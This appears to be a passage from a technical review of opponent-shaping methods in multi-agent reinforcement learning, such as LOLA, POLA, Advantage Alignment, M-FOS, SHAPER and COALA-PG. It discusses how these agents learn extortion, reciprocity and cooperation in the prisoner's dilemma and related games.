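In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so neither can gain by cooperating. With exact gradients, 98.8% of pairs of LOLA agents learned the only equilibrium, which is to play heads half the time. Naive learners never did. An agent that anticipates its opponent's next step can predict that exploiting a bias in the opponent's play would leave it open to exploitation in turn.

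The Coin Game is a harder test, in which cooperation takes a sequence of moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can reach, they average zero points. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent neural network, which retains information about earlier events, and trained ten pairs of naive learners and ten pairs of LOLA agents. The naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. Among the LOLA agents, about 80% of the coins collected matched the collector's colour.

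Those agents had direct access to each other's network parameters. When they had to infer a model of the opponent from its actions, the share of matching coins fell to about 60%, compared with about 50% for indiscriminate collection. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in these models. Many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so watching an opponent can't reveal its parameters.

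### Whether LOLA would survive among other learning rules

In a round-robin tournament against four older algorithms, including Q-learning, LOLA agents earned the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

Foerster and colleagues also asked whether an agent could gain by looking one level further ahead. A second-order LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a LOLA agent, not a naive learner. The table gives the average rewards per step, with the row agent's reward first.

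| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner does better by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent learns naively, uses LOLA or uses second-order LOLA. Against a LOLA opponent, an agent gets −1.04 by using LOLA, −1.17 by using the second-order version and −1.54 by learning naively. So if these were the only three rules available, neither agent in a LOLA pair would gain by switching.

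This is not enough to show that LOLA is stable. Foerster and colleagues never paired second-order LOLA with itself, so the table doesn't show whether two second-order agents would also have reason to keep their rule. More importantly, all three rules improve a policy by small gradient steps. The table includes no opponent that searches more widely for a way to exploit LOLA, and Foerster and colleagues expected such exploiters to exist unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium learning rule. The results also come from one game and one step size. Schipper's impossibility theorem doesn't settle whether LOLA is stable, because LOLA uses the opponent's payoffs and so is not uncoupled.

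LOLA also gets more than an equal share against a naive learner, scoring −1.28 to its opponent's −1.54. But two LOLA agents cooperate on equal terms, and Meulemans and colleagues later offered an explanation for this.

### When both agents expect the other to give way

LOLA can make both agents worse off even when they start at a good equilibrium. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrated this with a game about two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. They pedal with forces x and y, and each wants to minimise a loss:

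L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term penalises both riders when their forces don't cancel, and the other term rewards each for pedalling forwards. When x + y = 1, neither rider alone can reduce its own loss, and the two losses add up to zero.

LOLA agents don't stay at x + y = 1, where the average loss is 0. If the first rider pushes harder, the second rider's next gradient step is to ease off, which would benefit the first. Each rider therefore pushes harder, expecting the other to yield, and neither does. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". In the game of chicken, it can end with both players crashing.

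Removing the shaping term would fix the problem, but it would also remove the reason to reciprocate. Without that term, the method reduces to an older one that Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead. A LookAhead agent predicts the opponent's next step and responds to it, but treats that step as something it can't influence. LookAhead agents mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so to produce reciprocity an agent has to account for its own effect on what the opponent learns, as well as predict the opponent's next step.

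Stable Opponent Shaping keeps the shaping term but multiplies it by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. It lowers p when full shaping would push too far against the LookAhead direction, and reduces it towards 0 as the agents approach a fixed point, where both agents' own gradients are zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, the method converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close to one, and that it can converge only to fixed points. In the tandem game it brought the average loss down to 0. In 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma it did about as well as LOLA, and the agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

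These guarantees cover convergence but not cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a learner that starts near it may stay there. Letcher and colleagues made the shaping fade only very close to fixed points, to keep the agents from settling at a poor one.

### Agents with consistent models of each other

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Some researchers suspected that this mistake caused the arrogance. One possible correction is to add levels, with each agent assuming that the other is one level below it, but the predicted updates don't always converge as the levels increase. Willi and colleagues showed that in the tandem game, with a step size of 1, the updates roughly double at each level.

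Consistent LOLA, or COLA, avoids this regress. Willi and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for each player, to produce parameter updates that are consistent with each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the updates and α is the common step size, the networks try to satisfy

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each player's update is then the right one given the update that the other will in fact make.

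Consistency did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent players can still move away from stable fixed points in the tandem game, and found the same in experiments. LOLA's mistaken assumption about the opponent therefore cannot be the whole cause of the arrogance. The assumption does seem to cause some of LOLA's instability, since COLA converged at higher step sizes than LOLA did.

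COLA's results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret. At a high step size, the agents came close to the best total payoff. Willi and colleagues say in their introduction that COLA doesn't find tit-for-tat, but in their results they describe the learned policy as a similar, noisier strategy. The networks also satisfied the consistency equations less closely in this game than in most of the others. It is fair to conclude that the agents cooperated and that their cooperation was at least partly conditional.

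Another experiment used a small ultimatum game. The proposer could split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other player could reject only the unequal split. At a high step size, COLA was the only method that reliably reached the equal split. At low step sizes, every method ended with the unequal split.

### The same behaviour with different weights

In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found a different fault in LOLA. They gave two neural networks different weights that produced exactly the same policy, but after one LOLA update to each, the policies were very different. LOLA measures a step by how far it moves the parameters, and the same movement can change behaviour a lot in one network and hardly at all in another.

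How a policy is parameterized affects whether agents learn to cooperate at all. Zhao and colleagues used a game in which each player can put 1 into a pot, which is then multiplied by a factor f and shared equally. When f is 1.33, a player who contributes loses about a third and gives the other player about two thirds. With a separate parameter for each of the five memory-one probabilities and well-chosen settings, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. With neural networks, it failed at lower values of f. When the researchers kept the five parameters but combined them differently, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, even though every policy was still available.

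Under the paper's fairly loose criterion, a pair of agents had found tit-for-tat if it earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and each agent cooperated less than 65% of the time after the opponent had defected. The paper acknowledges that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and also reports the underlying probabilities.

Their alternative, proximal LOLA or POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. The agent seeks a new policy with a high return after the opponent has responded, minus a penalty for how far its action probabilities have moved from the old ones. It assumes that the opponent updates the same way. The result of the ideal form of POLA doesn't depend on how either network encodes its policy. That form usually requires too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with many smaller gradient steps.

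The difference was clearest when the policies could use the whole history of play. LOLA pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate, but often ended up always defecting. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other, and they defected with high probability against a player that always defects. POLA also did better in the Coin Game, where its agents came close to the best cooperative score, while LOLA agents in the same set-up quickly learned to defect. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 80%, because the two versions of the game differ. POLA agents performed nearly as well when they had to learn a model of the opponent, because they infer its behaviour rather than its weights.

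The price is computation, since each update usually requires many simulated games.

### Shaping without differentiating through an update

LOLA, COLA and POLA all calculate how the opponent's parameters would change. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) drops that calculation. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's Q-value, the return the opponent can expect after taking it.

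The agent can influence those Q-values because they depend on how it responds to the opponent's actions. Suppose both players start by acting at random. If the agent begins to defect more often after the opponent defects, defection becomes worth less to the opponent, so the opponent should defect less. Similarly, cooperating more often after the opponent cooperates makes cooperation worth more to the opponent. LOQA adds a term for this influence to the agent's ordinary policy gradient.

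A memory-one LOQA agent learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. But Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that long training made it less likely to retaliate. Once both players always cooperated, the agent rarely saw a defection, and without that experience its response to defection began to deteriorate.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a player that always defects, they lost only 0.05 per step. POLA lost 0.03 against the same player but took eight hours to train, compared with two for LOQA. The LOQA agents had trained partly against stored copies of earlier versions of themselves. Agents trained without these copies cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit.

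Advantage Alignment reduces the method further. An advantage is the amount by which the return from what happened in a round exceeds the return expected beforehand. Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the agent's and the opponent's advantages in round t. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes its action in round t more likely if A₁(t) is positive. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace A₁(t) with

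A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t).

The sum in brackets covers all earlier rounds k and measures whether play has recently gone better or worse than expected for the agent. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone better than expected, the extra term reinforces actions that help the opponent and discourages actions that hurt it. If recent play has gone worse than expected, the term does the reverse.

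Duque and colleagues derived the formula from the agent's own return, although it resembles a rule for returning favours. If an opponent's earlier action benefited the agent, the agent's return increases when the opponent repeats it. The opponent will repeat the action if it has a high Q-value for the opponent, and the agent can raise that value by treating the opponent well afterwards. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOQA's shaping term has nearly the same form, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a technical condition on how the opponent's policy uses its parameters.

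Advantage Alignment agents with recurrent networks learned to play much like tit-for-tat in 16-round games. In a version of the Coin Game with a larger penalty, they cooperated with each other and didn't let a constant defector exploit them. In a negotiation game, two agents bid for items they value differently, and both do best if each takes the items it values more than the other does. Ordinary learners bid high for everything. Learners trained on the sum of both agents' rewards cooperated with each other, but didn't retaliate when an ordinary learner exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against a constant high bidder.

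Advantage Alignment also worked in Commons Harvest, a much larger setting where seven agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Each agent sees only part of the map, as an image. In the test, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that over-harvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a standard agent trained to exploit the situation scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and no rival method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the method to language models.

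Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment doesn't push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. This applies to mutual defection as much as to cooperation, so agents have to avoid settling on defection early. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) offers a reason they might. Early in training, the network that predicts returns lags behind an improving policy, so actual returns keep exceeding its predictions. The sum in brackets is then positive on average, and the formula reinforces actions that help the other agents, much as if the agent were being trained on everyone's rewards. This bias fades as the predictions improve.

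If that explanation is right, some of the early cooperation is not reciprocity. The finished agents still differ from those trained on summed rewards in how they respond to defectors in the negotiation game. The bias may start cooperation, and the reciprocal part of the formula may then make it conditional.

### Shaping what other agents believe

An agent can also influence an opponent within a single game by changing what the opponent believes. In hidden-role games such as Avalon, some players secretly work against the rest, and everyone tries to infer who they are. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) trained agents to account for those inferences. The agent estimates the probability that each observer assigns to each role the agent might have. After every action, it updates these estimates by Bayes' rule, based on how likely a player in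 each role would be to act that way. A learned value function estimates how good the resulting beliefs are for the agent, and training adjusts the policy to produce more favorable beliefs several moves later.

The mathematical structure resembles LOLA's, with the observer's beliefs in place of the opponent's parameters. The reward does not directly favor deception or honesty, so the agent can reveal its role to allies and hide it from enemies if that helps it win. In Avalon, the best version won 55.7% of games, compared with 34.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.3% for an earlier method that rewards deception directly. Results elsewhere were weaker. In a visual rescue game, planning three moves ahead gave a win rate of 20.5%, about twice that of ordinary learning but with a large margin of error, and planning five moves ahead did worse than not shaping.

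Sane and colleagues left LOLA and Advantage Alignment out of the comparison because of the computation they require. They tested their agents only against opponents that had trained alongside them. Their results show that shaping can work through beliefs, but provide little evidence about reciprocity, because winning a hidden-role game doesn't require an agent to return cooperation or punish defection.

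### Reciprocity in the policy and reciprocity in the reward

LOLA agents receive only the game's own payoffs, so if they learn to reward cooperation and punish defection, it is because doing so improved their anticipated returns. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich, who built reciprocity in by hand by training one cooperative policy and one defecting policy for the Coin Game, then writing a tit-for-tat rule to switch between them.

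In 2024, Zhou, Hong and Kao introduced Reciprocators, agents whose reward includes a term for reciprocity. A Reciprocator estimates how the opponent's actions have affected its return, and receives an extra reward for raising the opponent's return after the opponent has helped it and lowering that return after the opponent has harmed it. The aim is still to shape the opponent, by making helpful actions more valuable to it. Unlike LOLA, the method doesn't require knowledge of how the opponent learns.

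A Reciprocator's designers reward it for reciprocating, so the informative result in those experiments is that other learners come to cooperate with it. In the LOLA experiments, the reciprocity is itself a finding, because naive learners would have defected under the same payoffs.

The source of the reward also affects what counts as a sacrifice. Suppose an agent loses 3 game points by retaliating. If it trained only on game points, it has departed from its act-level best response. If it is a Reciprocator and receives a 4-point bonus for retaliating, its total reward rises by 1. An observer who counts only game points would see commitment in both cases, but the Reciprocator is taking the action that earns it more reward.

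## Experiments with agents trained over an opponent's whole course of learning

The original version of LOLA looks one learning step ahead, but a commitment like Rowena's to high output can take far longer to benefit her. One remedy is to train an agent to maximize the total reward it receives while its opponent learns.

### Many episodes in one trial

Suppose the opponent is a naive learner with a random starting policy. It plays an episode of the game, takes a gradient step, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. The shaping agent plays in every episode, and its score is the total reward it earns across them. After this sequence, called a trial, the experimenters update the shaping agent's parameters and start another trial with a new learner, again with a random starting policy.

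In the notation used for LOLA, with M episodes in a trial, the shaping agent maximises

E[ V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽¹⁾) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᴹ⁾) ], where θ₂⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ = θ₂⁽ᵐ⁾ + η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᵐ⁾).

In some methods the agent's own policy θ₁ also changes from one episode to the next.

The opponent's learning rule is now part of the environment, like the rules of the game. If that rule stays the same in every trial, the shaping agent faces a stationary problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can solve without access to the opponent's gradients. Meulemans and colleagues show that LOLA is a special case of this setup in which the trial contains one simulated update, the simulated learner starts from the real opponent's current parameters, and the agent takes a single gradient step instead of solving the whole problem.

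### M-FOS, the Good Shepherd and SHAPER

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called M-FOS. In simple repeated games, it observes the policies both players used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, so M-FOS takes ten as input and outputs five. The payoffs were those used to test LOLA, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Each trial lasted 100 updates.

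M-FOS averaged −0.51 against naive learners, which averaged −2.14. The learners did worse than if they had always defected, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was fairly cooperative. It then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection, and the learner's gradient steps were too small to keep up with the switches.

Extortion in the strict sense makes cooperation the opponent's best reply, so it can't push a well-informed opponent below −2. To test for extortion, Lu and colleagues let the opponent see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and its policy was close to Press and Dyson's extortion formula. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected behaviour, reports that this surprised the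 M-FOS team.

When trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a standard policy-gradient method instead, the two agents scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, used a much more limited agent, which chooses one memory-one policy and keeps it for all 50 of the learner's updates. This makes it a Stackelberg leader whose follower learns gradually. They trained the agent in two ways. One method differentiated through the learner's whole course of learning. The other, evolution strategies, perturbed the policy at random and moved it towards the perturbations that earned more reward, so it needed no access to the learner's internal workings.

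In eleven of twelve symmetric two-player games, the resulting policy only matched the best of the standard alternatives, which included tit-for-tat, Pavlov and constant defection. In the other game, the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all of them.

The same method can also benefit the learners. In another experiment, Balaguer and colleagues had the agent divide a common fund among four contributors and rewarded it for the contributors' total welfare. It outperformed several standard sharing rules with simulated learners and with 236 groups of people, although the researchers discarded 39% of the human responses because participants dropped out. Shaping leads to extortion when the outer optimiser, the process that selects the agent's policy, rewards only the agent's own payoff.

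*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHAPER, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from episode to episode and clears it only when the trial ends. SHAPER controls only its own actions and cannot see the opponent's policy, so it has to infer from play what the opponent is doing and how the opponent is changing. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies and compared it with versions of the other two agents. Each cell gives the shaping agent's reward first and the naive learner's second, per round in the first two games and per episode in the third.

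| Shaping agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | "IPD in the Matrix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every shaping agent scored higher than the learner it faced. The Good Shepherd's result looks like mild extortion, since the learner still did better than it would have by defecting. The learner facing SHAPER averaged close to −3, the payoff for cooperating with a constant defector, so SHAPER mostly benefited from an opponent that learned too slowly. In matching pennies, a fixed policy gains nothing because the learner can exploit any bias in it, so only the agents with memory outscored the learner.

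"IPD in the Matrix" is the exception to the pattern. Players walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, and the mix they hold sets their chance of cooperating when they meet. Both players earned far more when one was a shaping agent than when both were naive learners. SHAPER achieved this without reciprocating, by picking up nearly all the coins early in a trial, especially the Defect coins, which left the learner with little except Cooperate coins to learn from.

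The Coin Game turned out to be a poor test. Khan and colleagues found that a practised agent could win simply by reaching every coin before a beginner did. An agent can also often tell from the current position what the players have just done, so it can retaliate without memory.

### Reciprocity as an investment

In one test, Khan and colleagues froze the learner after two episodes. SHAPER then stopped shaping it and switched to constant defection, which is the best reply to both a frozen cooperator and a frozen defector. SHAPER averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version that lost its memory between episodes.

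SHAPER's earlier cooperation was therefore not a commitment in the sense used here. It gave up reward in one episode to earn more in later ones, which can be the act-level best response over the whole trial. The Good Shepherd comes closer to commitment because it still rewards cooperation in the learner's last episode, when there is no further learning to influence. But it cannot do otherwise, because its designers fixed its policy for the whole trial.

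### Why the opponent's batches matter

Meulemans and colleagues found a flaw in how earlier policy-gradient methods assigned credit in these trials. A naive learner plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages what it learns from them into a single update. One action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on that update, but the update changes how the learner plays in all B games.

Suppose B is 16. By defecting once, the agent gains 1 in that game but makes the learner slightly less cooperative, so the agent later loses 0.1 in each of the 16 games, or 1.6 in total, which is more than it gained. A method that follows each game separately counts only 0.1 of that loss against the gain of 1, so it learns to defect.

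Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), corrects this. As in an ordinary policy gradient, it changes the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that follows. For an action in game b, that reward is

(1/B) × [the rest of this episode's rewards in game b] + (1/B) × [all later episodes' rewards, summed over all B games].

The method then sums the results over all actions and all games. In the example, it correctly compares a gain of 1/16 with a loss of 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased, and it needs neither second derivatives nor the opponent's parameters. They also reconstructed the M-FOS policy gradient from its published code and found that it lacks the 1/B factor on the current episode, so it gives immediate reward B times too much weight.

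The comparison used ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with 20 episodes to a trial, batches of 16 and five training runs. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents trained with either faulty rule. They kept defection low early in the trial and exploited the learner towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. The fault in this rule does not undermine the earlier M-FOS results in the prisoner's dilemma, which came from exact returns or evolutionary search.

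### How extortion can turn into cooperation

An agent is learning-aware if its training accounts for its opponent's learning. The results so far suggest that such agents exploit naive ones, but Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents that cooperated with each other, scoring −1.01 each with policies close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners and learns reciprocity in self-play.

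Meulemans and colleagues explained this with 32 training runs of memory-one agents, using exact gradients. Each player got a reward of 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Learning-aware agents first trained against naive learners only. They learned extortion, even when they started out always defecting. In a further check over 64 runs, the extortion formula fitted the learned policies far better than it fitted random ones. The fit wasn't exact, and there was no reason to expect it to be, because the agents were maximising their total payoff over the learner's whole course of learning and not only the final payoff.

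The researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. In this phase, each agent followed its ordinary gradient, as a naive learner would. Learning awareness had already produced policies that made cooperation rewarding.

A simple case shows why this can happen. With these payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the quickest-reacting extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. Its degree of reciprocity is therefore 5/7. A patient opponent gains by cooperating more whenever the degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, which here is one half. Two such extortioners playing each other have a long-run average payoff of zero, but each would gain by cooperating more. For an extortion factor χ, the degree of reciprocity is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which is above one half however large χ is.

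This calculation covers only the first steps. If the agents also begin to cooperate after defections, their reciprocity falls. The incentive could then disappear before they reach full cooperation, though it didn't in the experiments.

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in groups. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached robust cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent learns to reward cooperation by playing against naive learners, which moves it from defection towards extortion. Playing against other learning-aware agents then moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Without naive learners, no agent sees another learn within a trial, so agents have no evidence that rewarding cooperation would produce more of it.

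The same pattern appeared with recurrent networks that learned from sampled play, where 75% of a learning-aware agent's opponents were naive. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Groups trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, with naive learners still in the pool, they averaged rewards of 0.850 and 0.853 respectively, not far below the reward of 1 for full cooperation.

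### Cleaning a river

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a single action, but in CleanUp-lite it takes many moves. Two players share a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple gives a reward of 1, but apples appear more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and stop appearing once there are three patches of dirt. Each player wants the river clean but would like the other to clean it. A player can clean, harvest, or "zap" the other player, which freezes that player for five steps.

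Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the rival methods. The learners came to zap less and clean much more than the COALA-PG agents did. The COALA-PG agents exploited the learners, but in a fairly productive way, since the river was cleaner and the learners also earned more than they did against the other trained agents.

In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents playing each other divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with the other methods. These results, from five runs, are good evidence of cooperation in a harder game but weaker evidence of reciprocity, because a low rate of zapping doesn't show how an agent would treat a partner who stopped cleaning.

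Meulemans and colleagues also helped the naive opponents in the mixed groups by starting each one as a copy of a current learning-aware agent. An untrained opponent would have learned too slowly to matter within a trial of five episodes.

### Why looking further ahead broke LOLA

LOLA agents cooperate even without naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is because each agent simulates its opponent as a naive learner. Because the simulated opponent learns, the agent has a reason to extort it. But the simulation covers only a few learning steps, so the simulated opponent's policy stays close to that of the real opponent, which is also an extortioner. The agent is in effect still playing against extortion, which pushes it towards cooperation. This would also explain why LOLA takes more than an equal share from a naive learner but cooperates on equal terms with a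 copy of itself.

The account predicts that agents should do worse when they look further ahead. After twenty look-ahead steps, the simulated opponent no longer resembles the real one, so the agent responds to a learner that is easier to influence than its actual opponent. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents with between one and twenty look-ahead steps, using 64 runs. Pairs with few steps cooperated, and rewards fell as the number of steps grew. The frozen-policy test described earlier confirmed that the low rewards at twenty steps came from mutual extortion.

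The researchers could fix this by mixing in the ordinary gradient, which responds to the opponent as it is now. Agents that looked one or two steps ahead needed none of the ordinary gradient, but for agents that looked twenty steps ahead, it made up 60% of the update.

### How far self-interest explains the result

No agent in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments receives a reward for being fair or for the other agent's success. The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the claim that self-interest is enough to produce cooperation if agents are far-sighted.

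The group needs naive learners to avoid mutual defection, and the experimenters supply them. After each trial, the experimenters discard what a naive learner has learned and bring in a new one to be extorted. Outside the laboratory, naive learners might not stay naive. In the comparison of learning rules that accompanied LOLA, a naive learner always gained by switching to LOLA. If every agent could make a similar switch, the group would lose the naive learners it needs.

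The starting policy also matters. Without naive learners, a pair that started with extortion reached cooperation, while learning-aware groups that had not started that way did not. Lu and colleagues had also reported that training two M-FOS agents against each other depended heavily on initialisation. They solved this by starting with only naive partners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

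Later re-runs confirm that the schedule matters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored agents on how well they did against copies of themselves, with 0 for the worst entrant in their tournament and 1 for the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners scored 0.005. A version trained with the self-play schedule scored 1.028, which could exceed 1 because that version was not a tournament entrant. So extortioners have to go on training together, not just meet, before they cooperate.

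Results for ordinary gradient learners also depend on their starting point. Of Wolfe and Plotkin's 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, only 1.1% escaped mutual defection, and all of those had started with cooperation rates between 0.43 and 0.87.

When naive learners are in the pool, the starting policy matters much less. Meulemans and colleagues started agents at almost pure defection in a mixed group, and the agents still learned to cooperate. At pure defection, the gradient favours only one change to an agent's policy, cooperating sometimes after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. The agents learned this quickly and only later began cooperating in the opening round. Agents that started with tit-for-tat drifted away from it because a slightly different policy shaped naive learners faster, but they kept cooperating fully with each other.

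Some later agents have a reward that isn't purely selfish. Lee and colleagues' agent, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its own policy. By the end of a run, a naive learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds over a whole run. But self-play made up 40% of DUOS's initial training, and in those games Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both players' returns, so the cooperation between copies isn't evidence of how self-interested agents behave.

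The remaining condition is that one side updates more slowly. A COALA-PG agent's parameters stay fixed while a naive learner updates twenty times, so the training schedule makes the COALA-PG agent the leader. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because LOLA learns on the same fast timescale as a naive learner, and they expected COALA-PG to extort it in the same way.

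Moving first can matter just as much. In the game of chicken, LOLA tends to go straight after a single update. M-FOS had to begin with a random policy and lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, it won 0.5 to −1.5. In both cases the experimenters decided which agent could commit, and an agent can't count on such an advantage against an equally capable opponent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) criticises the fixed split between fast and slow learners, and reports the same path from extortion to cooperation without it.

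## Ordinary reinforcement learners: varied partners and pricing algorithms

In the experiments described so far, agents learned to reciprocate mostly because researchers had built the opponent's learning into their training. Ordinary learners are trained without this, and an isolated pair of them usually ends up defecting. But ordinary learners do cooperate in several settings where researchers change whom they play against, what they know about their partners, or how many actions they have. Some also react to a defection in a way that looks like punishment, although the evidence that this deters defection is mixed.

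### Adapting to an unknown partner

Weis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues, in which mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1 per round. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy with five randomly drawn probabilities. It saw the history of the current game but was not told which kind of partner it had.

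The researchers tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method in which the network also learns to predict returns, and these predictions serve as the baseline. The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict what will happen next in a game, including its own actions. To choose an action, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, estimates the return Q of each action, and shifts its behaviour accordingly:

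new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(β · Q)

β sets the size of the shift. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats 30 times. Both methods count the partner's later reactions in the same game when evaluating an action. Neither includes the term that LOLA and its successors added for how the partner's weights will change between games. Both still converged to cooperation between learning agents over 10 random seeds.

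Weis and colleagues explain this in steps and tested each one separately. Random memory-one policies call for different replies, because only some reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile. An agent therefore gains by watching its partner for a few rounds and then adjusting. A PPI agent trained only on random policies learned to do this. Its weights stayed fixed during the test games, but within each game its play moved towards the best reply to the policy it faced. Adapting through the network's memory, without changing its weights, is called in-context learning.

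An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted within that game, much as a naive learner can be extorted over a series of games. The researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms. In the A2C version, the new agent earned more, about 1.25 a round compared with about 0.9 for PPI, but its play was irregular. It may have exploited a quirk of the frozen network instead of learning a regular extortion policy.

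Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Each could still adapt, so each pressured the other to cooperate more during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same path from extortion to cooperation with naive learners in the group. The path was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

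Two variations on the main experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers removed the random policies, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt. (For PPI, they also removed them from the games used to pretrain the network.) In the other, they kept the random policies but told the agent at the start of each game which policy it was facing, or that its partner was another learner. The second variation is more informative because the agents still met the same range of partners. An agent that knows its partner's probabilities doesn't have to work out how to respond by watching its partner's moves, and it can treat other learners as a separate case. It therefore doesn't learn to adapt to other learners in a way they could exploit, and two such agents defect like naive learners trained only against each other.

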